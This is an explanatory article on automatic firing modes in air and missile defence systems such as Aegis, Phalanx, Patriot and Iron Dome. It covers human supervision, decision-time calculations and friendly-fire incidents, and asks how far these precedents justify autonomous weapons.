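# Automatic firing in air and missile defence: the limits Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome kept, and what they justify

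## What automatic firing means and which systems use it

Air and missile defence systems find incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets and shells, usually by radar, and shoot them down before they reach a ship, a base or a town. Many can do this without a human order for each shot, because the threat may arrive before a person has time to give one. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the first automatic air defence system was the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented during the Second World War. Radars and fire-control computers have improved a great deal since then, but they still work on the same principle.

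### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to firing at it and judging the result. Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an air base defended by a battery of Patriot, a US ground-based missile system. The battery's radar sends out radio pulses and detects the missile from the pulses that bounce back. The computer uses repeated reflections to build a track, its running record of one object's position, speed and assumed identity. It then compares the track's speed, altitude, course and signals with preset values, called classification criteria, and labels the object a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an aircraft.

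The next step is identification, which means working out whose object it is. The system sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a technique called identification friend or foe (IFF). SIPRI notes that IFF can positively identify only friends. A friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed gives no answer, and neither does an enemy missile.

The computer ranks the remaining tracks by the danger they pose and assigns an interceptor to the most urgent. A Patriot launcher can be ready to fire in under nine seconds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. In flight, the interceptor sends data to the radar, which tracks it and helps guide it. The battery then assesses whether the target is gone. If it is still coming and time remains, the battery fires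 again.

A person can control this sequence at several points. Before any target appears, a commander decides whether to switch the system on and which criteria it will use. During the engagement, an operator can correct a wrong classification, approve or refuse the shot, or stop an attack that has already begun.

In semi-automatic mode, an air defence system finds and proposes targets but fires only when a person authorises it. In automatic engagement mode, it fires at any target that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Patriot has both modes. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks, sends the IFF queries and recommends targets. An operator in the control station then makes the "go/no go decision", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes from the defence publisher Janes.

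Writers on autonomous weapons describe the same difference as having a person in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop must approve each shot, while a person on the loop watches and can stop firing that the machine has begun. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) adds a third arrangement, out of the loop, in which the weapon selects its own targets and nobody can monitor or halt it. The paper's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into any that match its criteria.

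A person on the loop has less power than the phrase may suggest. Scharre and Horowitz accept that an engagement may be too short for an operator to prevent a wrong shot. The operator can reliably prevent only the next one.

These terms don't measure how sophisticated a machine is. A land mine is very simple, yet it goes off with no person in the loop, while an advanced homing missile may strike only the target a pilot chose. The tests behind an automatic shot can also be simple. Phalanx is a gun that defends warships, and before it fires, its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a preset range.

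The people who field a weapon can also choose a different mode from the one its builders chose. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each strike, which puts that operator in the loop.

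### The four systems

Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, consists of a powerful radar, computers and the weapons they direct. It defends the ship, and the carriers and other vessels it escorts, against aircraft and missiles, and it also handles surface ships and submarines. The radar can follow more than 100 targets while it searches for others and guides missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Surface-to-air missiles engage attackers at a distance, and the ship's guns engage any that get through. The first Aegis ship, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. By about 2017 the US Navy had 84 such ships, and Australia, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Spain also use the system. According to SIPRI, crews use its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

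Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, the last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. It covers only the area close around the ship. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea, and says the current version can also hit small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a single mounting performs every step from search to cease-fire, so it needs no help from the ship's other systems. Scharre and Horowitz say 25 navies use it. A land version, the Centurion C-RAM, shoots down only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this narrower target list to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

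Patriot protects a particular place, such as a base or a city, against aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its radar has a range of more than 100 kilometres. A battery has several launchers, but only the control station is crewed, typically by three people. The US Army activated the first Patriot battalion in May 1982 and first used the system in combat in January 1991, against an Iraqi Scud missile. (The appendix to Scharre and Horowitz's paper gives 2002 as the date of introduction, which cannot be right for the system as a whole.) According to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 18 countries operate it. Patriot crews also use "autonomous operation" to mean that a battery is working without contact with its headquarters, though it may still need a person's approval for every shot.

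Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends Israeli towns and military sites against short-range rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and more recently against drones. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, it has a range of up to 70 kilometres and one battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and saves interceptors by not firing at those headed for open ground. During the 2014 war in Gaza, armed groups fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds at Israel, and Iron Dome shot down 735 of the roughly 800 that threatened populated areas. According to SIPRI, the choice of mode for Iron Dome, as for Patriot, depends on the kind of threat, how close it is and the circumstances of the operation.

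### How many states have them

SIPRI found in 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and that 63 of them had more than one type. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under human supervision without approval of each shot. The counts differ largely because SIPRI included semi-automatic systems, in which a person approves every shot, while Scharre and Horowitz looked for the supervised automatic mode. However, they also included systems that protect tanks and other vehicles, and countries that were still developing such defences.

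Neither number shows how many armed forces let these systems fire automatically. SIPRI found public information on rules of engagement too scarce for detailed comparison. The US Army, for example, no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past fratricide (the mistaken destruction of one's own or allied forces), although the system still has the capability. Later writers still use the old totals. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), for instance, repeated SIPRI's figure of 89.

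### The argument from precedent

These systems are the basis of an argument for letting other weapons fire automatically. Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, and for more than forty years armed forces facing them have let the machine fire rather than lose the ship or the base. The rule that a human must authorise every shot has therefore never been absolute, and armed forces have already set it aside where following it would have left people defenceless. If drones and missiles bring the same time pressure to other kinds of combat, consistency requires allowing automatic fire there too. Anyone who accepts Phalanx and rejects the new weapon needs to explain how they differ.

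For decades, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have been able to select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) makes this point in response to a debate that often treats such weapons as a thing of the future. Scharre and Horowitz call these defences essential to survival in modern war and object to any proposed rule on autonomous weapons that would cover them.

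The argument also bears on decisions the US government is making now. By July 2026 a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review its directive on autonomy in weapons. In early October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

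However, armed forces accepted automatic firing only within four limits, and the argument applies to a new weapon only to the extent that those limits do.

One limit is the class of target. The systems fire at missiles, rockets, shells, aircraft and, in the case of Phalanx, small boats. They do not search for people, but aircraft and boats can have people in them, so the limit does not guarantee that nobody dies. Some weapons already lack this limit. SIPRI identified three models of robotic gun turret, from South Korea and Israel, whose usual targets are people.

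Another limit is defensive posture, which means the weapon responds to something approaching what it protects and does not go out to find targets. The third is geography. The system guards one ship, base or town, and crews keep it updated with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that it has zones where it can fire safely. The last is supervised activation. A commander decides to switch the system on, and a crew watches it and can shut it down. Scharre and Horowitz stress that the crew is in the same place as the weapon and can disable it by hand if the software fails or an enemy interferes with it.

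The Harpy keeps one limit, since it attacks radars, which are objects, but it lacks the others. It searches for its targets, it can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and nobody supervises its choice of target. Time pressure does not explain these features, because the radars it attacks are not about to hit the people who launched it.

Bode and Watts reject the precedent even within its limits. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that operators have drifted from active control to passive supervision, with few but impossibly complex tasks, and that governments have come to treat this as normal without ever openly deciding to. Long use would then prove that armed forces got used to automatic firing, without showing that they were right to. The US Army's retreat from Patriot's automatic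 mode gives that view some support, but it also shows that an armed force can withdraw permission to fire automatically.

The dispute turns on details that the general argument leaves out. Someone who must approve an automatic mode, or judge a claim that speed requires one, has eight questions to settle:

1. Is the time really too short? The answer depends on when the sensors first give usable warning, when a shot would come too late, and how long a trained crew needs in between.
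2. How much of the sequence needs automating? Faster detection, tracking and ranking may leave enough time for a person to approve the shot.
3. What may the system fire at, and how reliably do its classification criteria separate those targets from airliners and friendly aircraft?
4. Where may it fire, and what is it defending?
5. Who holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot, and who may switch the automatic mode on and off?
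6. Can the supervisor really intervene, given the information on the screen, the training and the seconds available?
7. Which rules fix these limits, and who can waive them?
8. Does a new weapon share the features that made automatic firing acceptable in the old ones, or only their speed?

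## Working out whether a person has time to decide

The clock starts when a sensor first detects the threat and stops at the last moment when a shot could still protect the target. The radar, the computer and the interceptor's flight use up part of that time. A person can use only what remains:

Time to decide = F − C − I − R

- F is the threat's flight time from detection to the last safe intercept point, the closest distance at which the defender can destroy it without debris hitting what it protects.
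- C is the time the radar and computer need to form a track and classify it.
- I is the interceptor's flight time to that point, plus any delay in launching it.
- R is a reserve for a second shot in case the first one misses.

*Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Ousborne's 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses "reaction time" for the whole interval from detection to launch. That interval includes both C and the person's decision, so a reader can't tell from a quoted reaction time how long a person would have to decide.

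The result is meaningful only when compared with the time a trained crew needs to decide. If the crew needs less time than the result, a person can approve the shot. If the crew needs more, but the result is still positive, automatic firing can save a ship that would be lost waiting for human approval. If the result is negative, even an automatic shot comes too late.

Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the television programme 60 Minutes in February 2024 that his crew detected anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes before impact. The Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, were firing these at ships in the Red Sea. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Smith had 9 to 15 seconds of that warning in which to decide, and he thought this was enough for a well-practised crew. But ballistic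 missiles are easy to identify because little else flies like them, and an ambiguous track takes longer to judge.

### A missile skimming the sea

Some anti-ship missiles fly so low that the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers calculate the radar horizon as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is. For a radar at height h, the distance to the horizon is √(2 × 4/3 × 6,371 km × h), or about 4.12 km times the square root of the height in metres. A low-flying missile adds its own horizon distance, calculated the same way.

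For a radar 20 metres above the water, the formula gives 18.4 km. A missile at 5 metres adds 9.2 km, so the radar can first detect it at about 28 km. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* does the same calculation for an antenna at 30 metres and gets 31.8 km. The missile covers 28 km in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

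These warning times are best cases. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), sea-skimming missiles fly at 2 to 5 metres, and at 2 metres the slower missile's warning falls to about 80 seconds. A missile that reflects little radar energy may come well inside the horizon before the radar picks it out from the waves. Layers of humid air can also lengthen or shorten the radar's reach.

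To calculate decision time from warning time, suppose the last safe intercept point is 3 km from the ship, the track takes 10 seconds to form and classify, and the interceptor averages 600 metres per second. These values are illustrative, and judging a real system requires that system's own figures.

The slower missile reaches the 3 km point 82 seconds after detection. Subtracting 10 seconds for the track and 5 for the interceptor leaves 67 seconds. A second shot requires the first interceptor to arrive early enough for the crew to see whether it worked. If that check takes 5 seconds, the reserve for a second shot is about 15 seconds, which leaves the crew 52 seconds to decide.

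The faster missile reaches the 3 km point in under 25 seconds, which leaves about 10 seconds for a single shot. A second shot is impossible, because the first interceptor would have to leave the ship 7 seconds before the radar detected the missile. The National Research Council describes how, as missiles get faster, lower and harder to detect, the defence goes from shooting, checking and shooting again to two shots without a check, then one shot, then none. At five times the speed of sound, about 1,700 metres per second, the formula gives slightly less than zero seconds for a single shot. The ship then has to rely on decoys and jamming, however quickly its computer can fire.

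Phalanx leaves an operator even less time. NavWeaps gives distances for the Block 1 version, which in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600 metres. The slower missile covers the distance between those points in 18 seconds, so an alert operator might just manage to approve the burst. The faster missile covers it in five and a half seconds, close to the roughly six seconds that Bode and Watts give as the response time of several close-in systems. The gun's maximum effective range is only 1,490 metres. From there the slower missile hits the ship in 5 seconds and the faster one in 1.5.

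### USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea with its Phalanx. An official confirmed to Navy Times that the missile had come within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the ship (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Tollast (*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, 2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, the missile would have been five or six seconds from the ship.

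Nobody has said publicly whether the gun fired automatically or an operator authorised the burst. Press reports called Phalanx an automated system, but that describes what the weapon can do, not the mode its crew chose. The timing makes last-second human approval unlikely, but an operator could have approved the burst earlier, while the missile was still outside the gun's range.

It is also unclear why the missile got so close. US destroyers had until then intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, suggested to Navy Times that it may have flown too low for early detection, and that the ship may have tried its five-inch gun and missed. The horizon alone cannot explain it, because a ship should have about 90 seconds of warning of a missile at that speed.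 Either the radar detected it late, earlier shots missed, or the crew lost time in some other way. The Gravely incident therefore shows the value of a last layer of defence that works in seconds, but it is weak evidence that the crew had no time to decide.

### Ballistic missiles and rockets

Ballistic missiles fly much faster than cruise missiles but can leave more time to decide, because they climb high above the horizon, where radar can detect them from far away. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for the longer-range Al Hussein. It estimates that a Patriot crew takes 20 seconds to detect the launch and gather information, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the threat, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the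 interceptor.

The shortest of those flights lasts 180 seconds. Suppose the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile and must hit it at least 10 seconds before impact. If the crew learns of the launch at once, subtracting those 30 seconds and the two 20-second steps leaves it 110 seconds if it fires only one shot, nearly twice the longest identification time. Under the same assumptions, a six-minute flight leaves 290 seconds.

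The time left to decide depends heavily on when the warning arrives. If the crew first hears of the Al Samoud halfway through its flight, they have only 20 seconds to decide, which is enough to confirm an obvious threat but not to resolve a doubtful one. Interceptors that work only inside the atmosphere must hit the warhead in its last 10 to 40 seconds of flight, but the crew can authorise the shot well before then.

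Rockets from Gaza travel shorter distances. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees would stay in the air for √(2 × range ÷ g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, or about 29 seconds for a range of 4 km, 45 seconds for 10 km and 90 seconds for 40 km. These are calculated estimates, and a rocket fired at a lower angle arrives sooner.

If Iron Dome takes 5 seconds to form a track and predict the landing point, the interceptor flies for 10 seconds, and the hit must come at least 10 seconds before the rocket lands, the crew has about 4 seconds to decide on the rocket fired from 4 km, 20 seconds on the one from 10 km and 65 seconds on the one from 40 km. On these figures, the shortage of time by itself justifies automatic firing only for towns very close to the launch site. For towns further away, the case for automatic firing depends on how many rockets come at once.

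### Many threats at once

A crew that has time to decide on each missile alone can still run out of time when several arrive together. Suppose one operator needs 10 seconds per decision and each missile leaves 52 seconds, as in the example of the slower sea-skimmer. The operator can decide on five simultaneous missiles in 50 seconds, but would finish deciding on a sixth at 60 seconds, too late to fire with a second shot in reserve.

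Missiles that arrive one after another cause the same problem more slowly. If they come every *a* seconds and each decision takes *s* seconds, the *n*th missile arrives (*n* − 1) × *a* seconds after the first, and the operator finishes deciding on it *n* × *s* seconds after the first arrives. When *a* is smaller than *s*, the operator falls further behind with each missile, and the first late decision is the first one for which the gap between those two times exceeds 52 seconds.

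| Time between arrivals | First late decision at 10 seconds each | First late decision at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6th missile | 4th missile |
| 5 seconds | 10th | 5th |
| 8 seconds | 23rd | 7th |
| 10 seconds | Never | 9th |
| 15 seconds | Never | Never |

Missiles rarely arrive at such regular intervals. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) assumes that they arrive at random intervals and that each ship can intercept only a certain number at a time. The paper models weapons, but the same mathematics applies to an operator. If decisions take 10 seconds on average and missiles arrive every 15 seconds on average, the operator keeps up overall. But some missiles arrive in clusters, and in a long raid about 18 per cent would wait more than 52 seconds for a decision.

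A second operator helps if the two can divide the tracks without duplicating or missing any. Automatic firing removes this queue, but another may form because a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at once. Ousborne noted in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already describing missiles that could time their flights to arrive almost together. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the sea-based missile defence programme, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the measure of Aegis is how it handles a raid rather than a single missile.

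The first months of fighting in the Red Sea did not test that. US destroyers mostly faced one or two targets at a time, Military Times reported in early 2024, and van Tol said it remained to be seen how crews would handle more complex attacks. Even on a heavy day, targets could arrive slowly. Task & Purpose describes an attack on the destroyer USS Carney with twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, or about one every 43 minutes if they were evenly spaced.

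### Aircraft leave more time, if the crew can use it

An aircraft at 4,000 metres comes above the horizon of a radar 20 metres up when it is almost 280 km away. At 250 metres per second, it takes about 17 minutes to come within 20 km. A crew that has 10 seconds to decide about a fast missile can therefore have many minutes to decide about an aircraft, using the same radar, computers and interceptors. Permission to fire automatically at the missile does not justify firing automatically at the aircraft. Aegis crews follow this reasoning and keep the system's fully automatic mode for anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot is a poor candidate for automatic fire at aircraft for similar reasons.

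The time available to decide also depends on distance from an airfield. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and in practice had less than one minute to decide. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on his crew's reports about the aircraft, some of which were wrong.

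The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives operators extra time, but that working close to an airfield can take most of it away. He also defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf, arguing that the greatest danger there was Iran's Silkworm missile, which could reach a ship in seconds. The same ship in the same waters therefore had minutes to deal with an approaching aircraft but only seconds to deal with a Silkworm.

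The crew of the Vincennes needed to find out what the aircraft was, and firing automatically would not have helped them do that. The chairman noted that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types. The crew would have made better use of the minutes they had by checking the displays, which showed the airliner climbing while a crew member reported that it was descending.

### Ways to gain time

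If the time is too short, an armed force can change the terms of the formula before it hands the decision to a machine. Detecting the threat earlier gains the most time. Raising the ship's radar from 20 to 40 metres extends the horizon by less than 8 km, which adds 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 8 against the faster. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres can have a line of sight to a missile 5 metres above the sea from 235 km away, which increases warning of the faster missile from 28 seconds to nearly four minutes.

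The aircraft must be in the air at the time, though, and the National Research Council warns that raising the radar does not make a stealthy missile reflect more. The data also has to reach the ship. Druggan said that newer Aegis ships can use another sensor's data to fire at a missile beyond their own horizon, but that each link adds delay and increases the error in the target's position.

A crew can sometimes get warning of an attack with little effort. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told 60 Minutes that Houthi reconnaissance drones often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. The crew can't track the coming missile from such a drone, but they know to be ready and where to look.

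Layered defences also give crews time, by leaving each ship fewer missiles to deal with. *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how fighters, cruisers and destroyers attack incoming missiles far from the ships they protect. The missiles that get through are no slower, however. GAO also criticised the US Navy for assuming perfect weather, equipment and crews when it estimated how well its defences would work. A calculation of decision time can go wrong in the same way if it assumes the best radar range and the fastest operator.

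Decoys and jamming can divert a missile without anyone shooting at it. A ship can use them on weaker evidence than it would need for an interceptor, because a decoy launched by mistake doesn't bring down an airliner. Iron Dome also saves time by ignoring rockets headed for open ground, because an operator approving shots has fewer to judge. Faster interceptors help less with a single shot, since doubling the interceptor's speed in the earlier example adds only 2.5 seconds.

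The remaining method is to make part of the decision in advance. Ousborne recommended that crews manage their weapons through doctrine, rules they enter before an attack, instead of reacting to each threat in real time. A captain might authorise operators to fire without asking first at any track that approaches from a hostile coast, below a set height and above a set speed. The operator then only has to check that the track meets those conditions. If that cuts each decision from 10 seconds to 4, one person with 52 seconds can handle 13 simultaneous missiles instead of five.

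The captain gives such an order without seeing the object it will apply to, so the order works only for threats the captain can describe precisely beforehand. A supersonic object 5 metres above the sea is fairly easy to describe, but an aircraft climbing out of an airfield that airliners and fighters share is much harder.

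## Choosing how much of the firing sequence to automate

A crew cannot work out by hand how to steer a missile into a moving aircraft. After the Second World War, sailors on US warships coordinated separate sensors and weapons. Radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons ended that arrangement because only a computer could run the constant feedback between radar and missile, as Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*. Every modern air defence system therefore automates the calculations. Armed forces have more choice about the steps that involve judgement, such as identifying the object, deciding to shoot and deciding to stop.

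### Aegis

Aegis offers the widest choice. Its radar and weapons take their orders from a computer called Command and Decision, which follows the doctrine a crew has entered. The fullest public account is Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre visited the US Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, where he watched a crew fire simulated missiles. He describes four settings:

- **Manual:** the crew selects the track, works out the firing solution (the data a missile needs to reach its target) and fires.
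- **Semi-Auto:** the computer produces part of the firing solution, and an operator decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile launches.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at any track that meets the criteria unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special is an automatic engagement mode. Auto SM keeps a person in the loop, despite its name. "SM" probably stands for Standard Missile, the US Navy's main ship-launched interceptor. Scharre doesn't list the steps that are automated in Auto SM but done by the crew in Semi-Auto.

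A doctrine statement ties one of these settings to a kind of track. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes the statements as if-then rules. The conditions can include a track's position, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, its IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. A crew could have two statements active at once, one applying Auto-Special to fast, low objects heading for the ship and another applying Auto SM to aircraft.

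The crew starts writing these statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that crews prepare one group for ordinary conditions, when they have time to examine each threat, and another for a saturation attack. A single button can activate the whole saturation group.

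The ship also has a physical safeguard, the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is at red or out of the switch, no voltage reaches the launchers, so a missile can't launch whatever the computer orders. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. When a crew reaches its operating area, it activates its doctrine with the key at red and checks whether any local traffic would have triggered a shot. Scharre writes that the switch controls all the ship's weapons, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical missile launchers. A captain should therefore check whether the key also stops the Phalanx.

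At Dahlgren the crew fired at one simulated track in each setting. In manual mode, three sailors called out each step as they finished it, and the missile launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special the missile launched a few seconds after the officer turned the key to green. Galluch then had the crew fire another missile in Auto-Special and destroy it in flight, to show that they could still cancel an automatic shot.

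These times help show which setting a threat requires. In the earlier sea-skimmer example, the slower missile leaves 52 seconds, which is enough for Semi-Auto and perhaps for manual firing. The faster missile leaves only 10 seconds, which makes a much stronger case for Auto-Special. The simulator times are probably optimistic, because the crew had one target and knew it was coming. Even so, automating calculation saved the most time, and the crew still decided when to fire. Anyone who argues that manual firing is too slow should therefore first check how fast Semi-Auto is.

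The Auto-Special demonstration also falls somewhere between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. The officer turned the key only after the track appeared, which came close to approving that shot. But the key permits every shot the active doctrine allows. With twenty tracks on the screen, turning it approves firing at all those that meet the criteria, including any that appear while the key is green.

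Sources differ on how much the US Navy uses Auto-Special. Montgomery writes that Navy doctrine requires a person to authorise firing, and that crews write their doctrine statements and use the switch so that the sequence stops for that authorisation. SIPRI found that crews use the fully automatic mode, but only against anti-ship cruise missiles. Galluch's account makes both plausible. He had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active, and thought Auto-Special should be kept for raids that would overwhelm the ten or twelve people on watch. The USS Mason captain's account suggests that people were approving shots in the Red Sea too, though this is an inference.

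The names of the four settings come from Scharre. Montgomery's description of doctrine supports his account independently because it draws on a 1987 article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, but she cites Scharre for the switch.

### Phalanx

Phalanx has fewer settings and automates more of the engagement. One radar antenna in the dome above the gun searches for threats, and a second follows the chosen target and the gun's own bullets. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, the computer calculates how close the bullets will pass to the target and shifts the aim until that distance is zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and no operator could do it fast enough by hand.

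In automatic mode the computer carries out the whole sequence, including assessing whether it has destroyed the target, but an operator can override it. In manual mode the computer still searches, tracks, identifies the threat and recommends firing, but the gun fires only when the operator gives the command.

Manual mode therefore leaves the operator only one quick task. At the NavWeaps distances given earlier, an alert operator might just manage it against the slower missile but probably not against the faster one. According to Naval Gazing, Phalanx also needs about three seconds to react to a new target, which leaves the operator even less time.

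Overriding an automatic burst also takes time, and rounds already fired cannot be recalled. In the two seconds an operator might need to notice a mistake and stop the gun, it fires 100 rounds at the early rate of 3,000 a minute, or 150 at the current rate of 4,500.

The current version, Block 1B, can combine human control of slow targets with automatic fire at fast ones. To engage a small boat, an operator finds it with an infrared camera and fires by hand, in bursts of 50 rounds with a pause between them to see the result. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the gun can engage automatically.

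Phalanx has failed or caused harm in standby, automatic and manual use. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx in standby because of the risk that it would fire at the wrong target. Two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and 37 sailors died. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that decoys radar-guided missiles. The chaff set off the Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, and four rounds hit the Missouri, slightly injuring one man. Naval Gazing's account implies that the gun was in automatic mode but doesn't state it.

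In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally shot down a US A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The ship's radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, and the operator ordered the gun to fire while the A-6 was still within range. Both crew members ejected safely. Human approval did not prevent the accident, because it applied to whatever the radar had locked on to.

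### Patriot

Patriot crews choose separately how much of engagement and identification to automate. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), one switch selects automatic or semi-automatic engagement, and another setting selects automatic or manual identification. A crew that fires every missile itself may therefore still rely on the computer to tell friend from enemy.

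In automatic engagement, operators mainly watch, but they can override the computer or engage a target by hand. In either mode, they can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He regards semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, but automatic mode as a break with everything that came before. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that the designers had adapted its automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The evidence for this is Hawley's memory of one conversation, though the engineer was in a position to know.

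Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable, because a nuclear war justified a very high tolerance for mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in airspace where many kinds of aircraft and missiles mix and the computer is more likely to mistake one for another. Its rules were also brittle, working on clear cases but failing on unusual or ambiguous ones.

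Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic feature is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the computer's choices while it continues to engage targets. An operator can stop a particular shot but has little means of making the computer treat a doubtful group of tracks more cautiously while it fires freely at the rest.

Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode. Between the late 1970s and Patriot's fielding in January 1984, Hawley worked on studies that supported not making it the normal mode against aircraft and other conventional threats. Under the first tactical guidance, units were not to use automatic mode. The Army kept it because the logic already existed from Safeguard, and because a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

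The 1987 manual differs slightly from Hawley. It leaves the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, and its introduction to the two modes does not ban automatic. The two accounts could both be right if the restriction came in other guidance, possibly classified, or if the Army had already loosened it by then. The manual is better evidence of which modes crews could select, but Hawley is better evidence of what the Army advised them to do.

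From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that semi-automatic mode could not provide enough help because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control each step.

That is a strong argument for letting a computer calculate the interception and time the launch, but a weaker one for letting it choose the target. With early warning, a crew could have well over a minute to approve a ballistic missile as a target, and could then leave the launch to the computer. Late warning or several missiles at once would make the case for automatic fire much stronger.

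After the war the Army stayed with automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, all from errors in labelling or identifying tracks, but the apparent success against Scuds outweighed them. His 1992 paper warning against this course had no effect.

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders still wanted automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but with a second look before each shot. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers in standby, so that the computer could select a target but not fire at it. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile,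 homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

### Iron Dome

Iron Dome's computer discards rockets headed for open ground. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it also uses preset parameters to separate rockets from other objects, assess whether a valuable target is in danger and calculate the interception. If the battery launches, its radar guides the interceptor for part of the flight, and the interceptor's own radar finds the target at the end.

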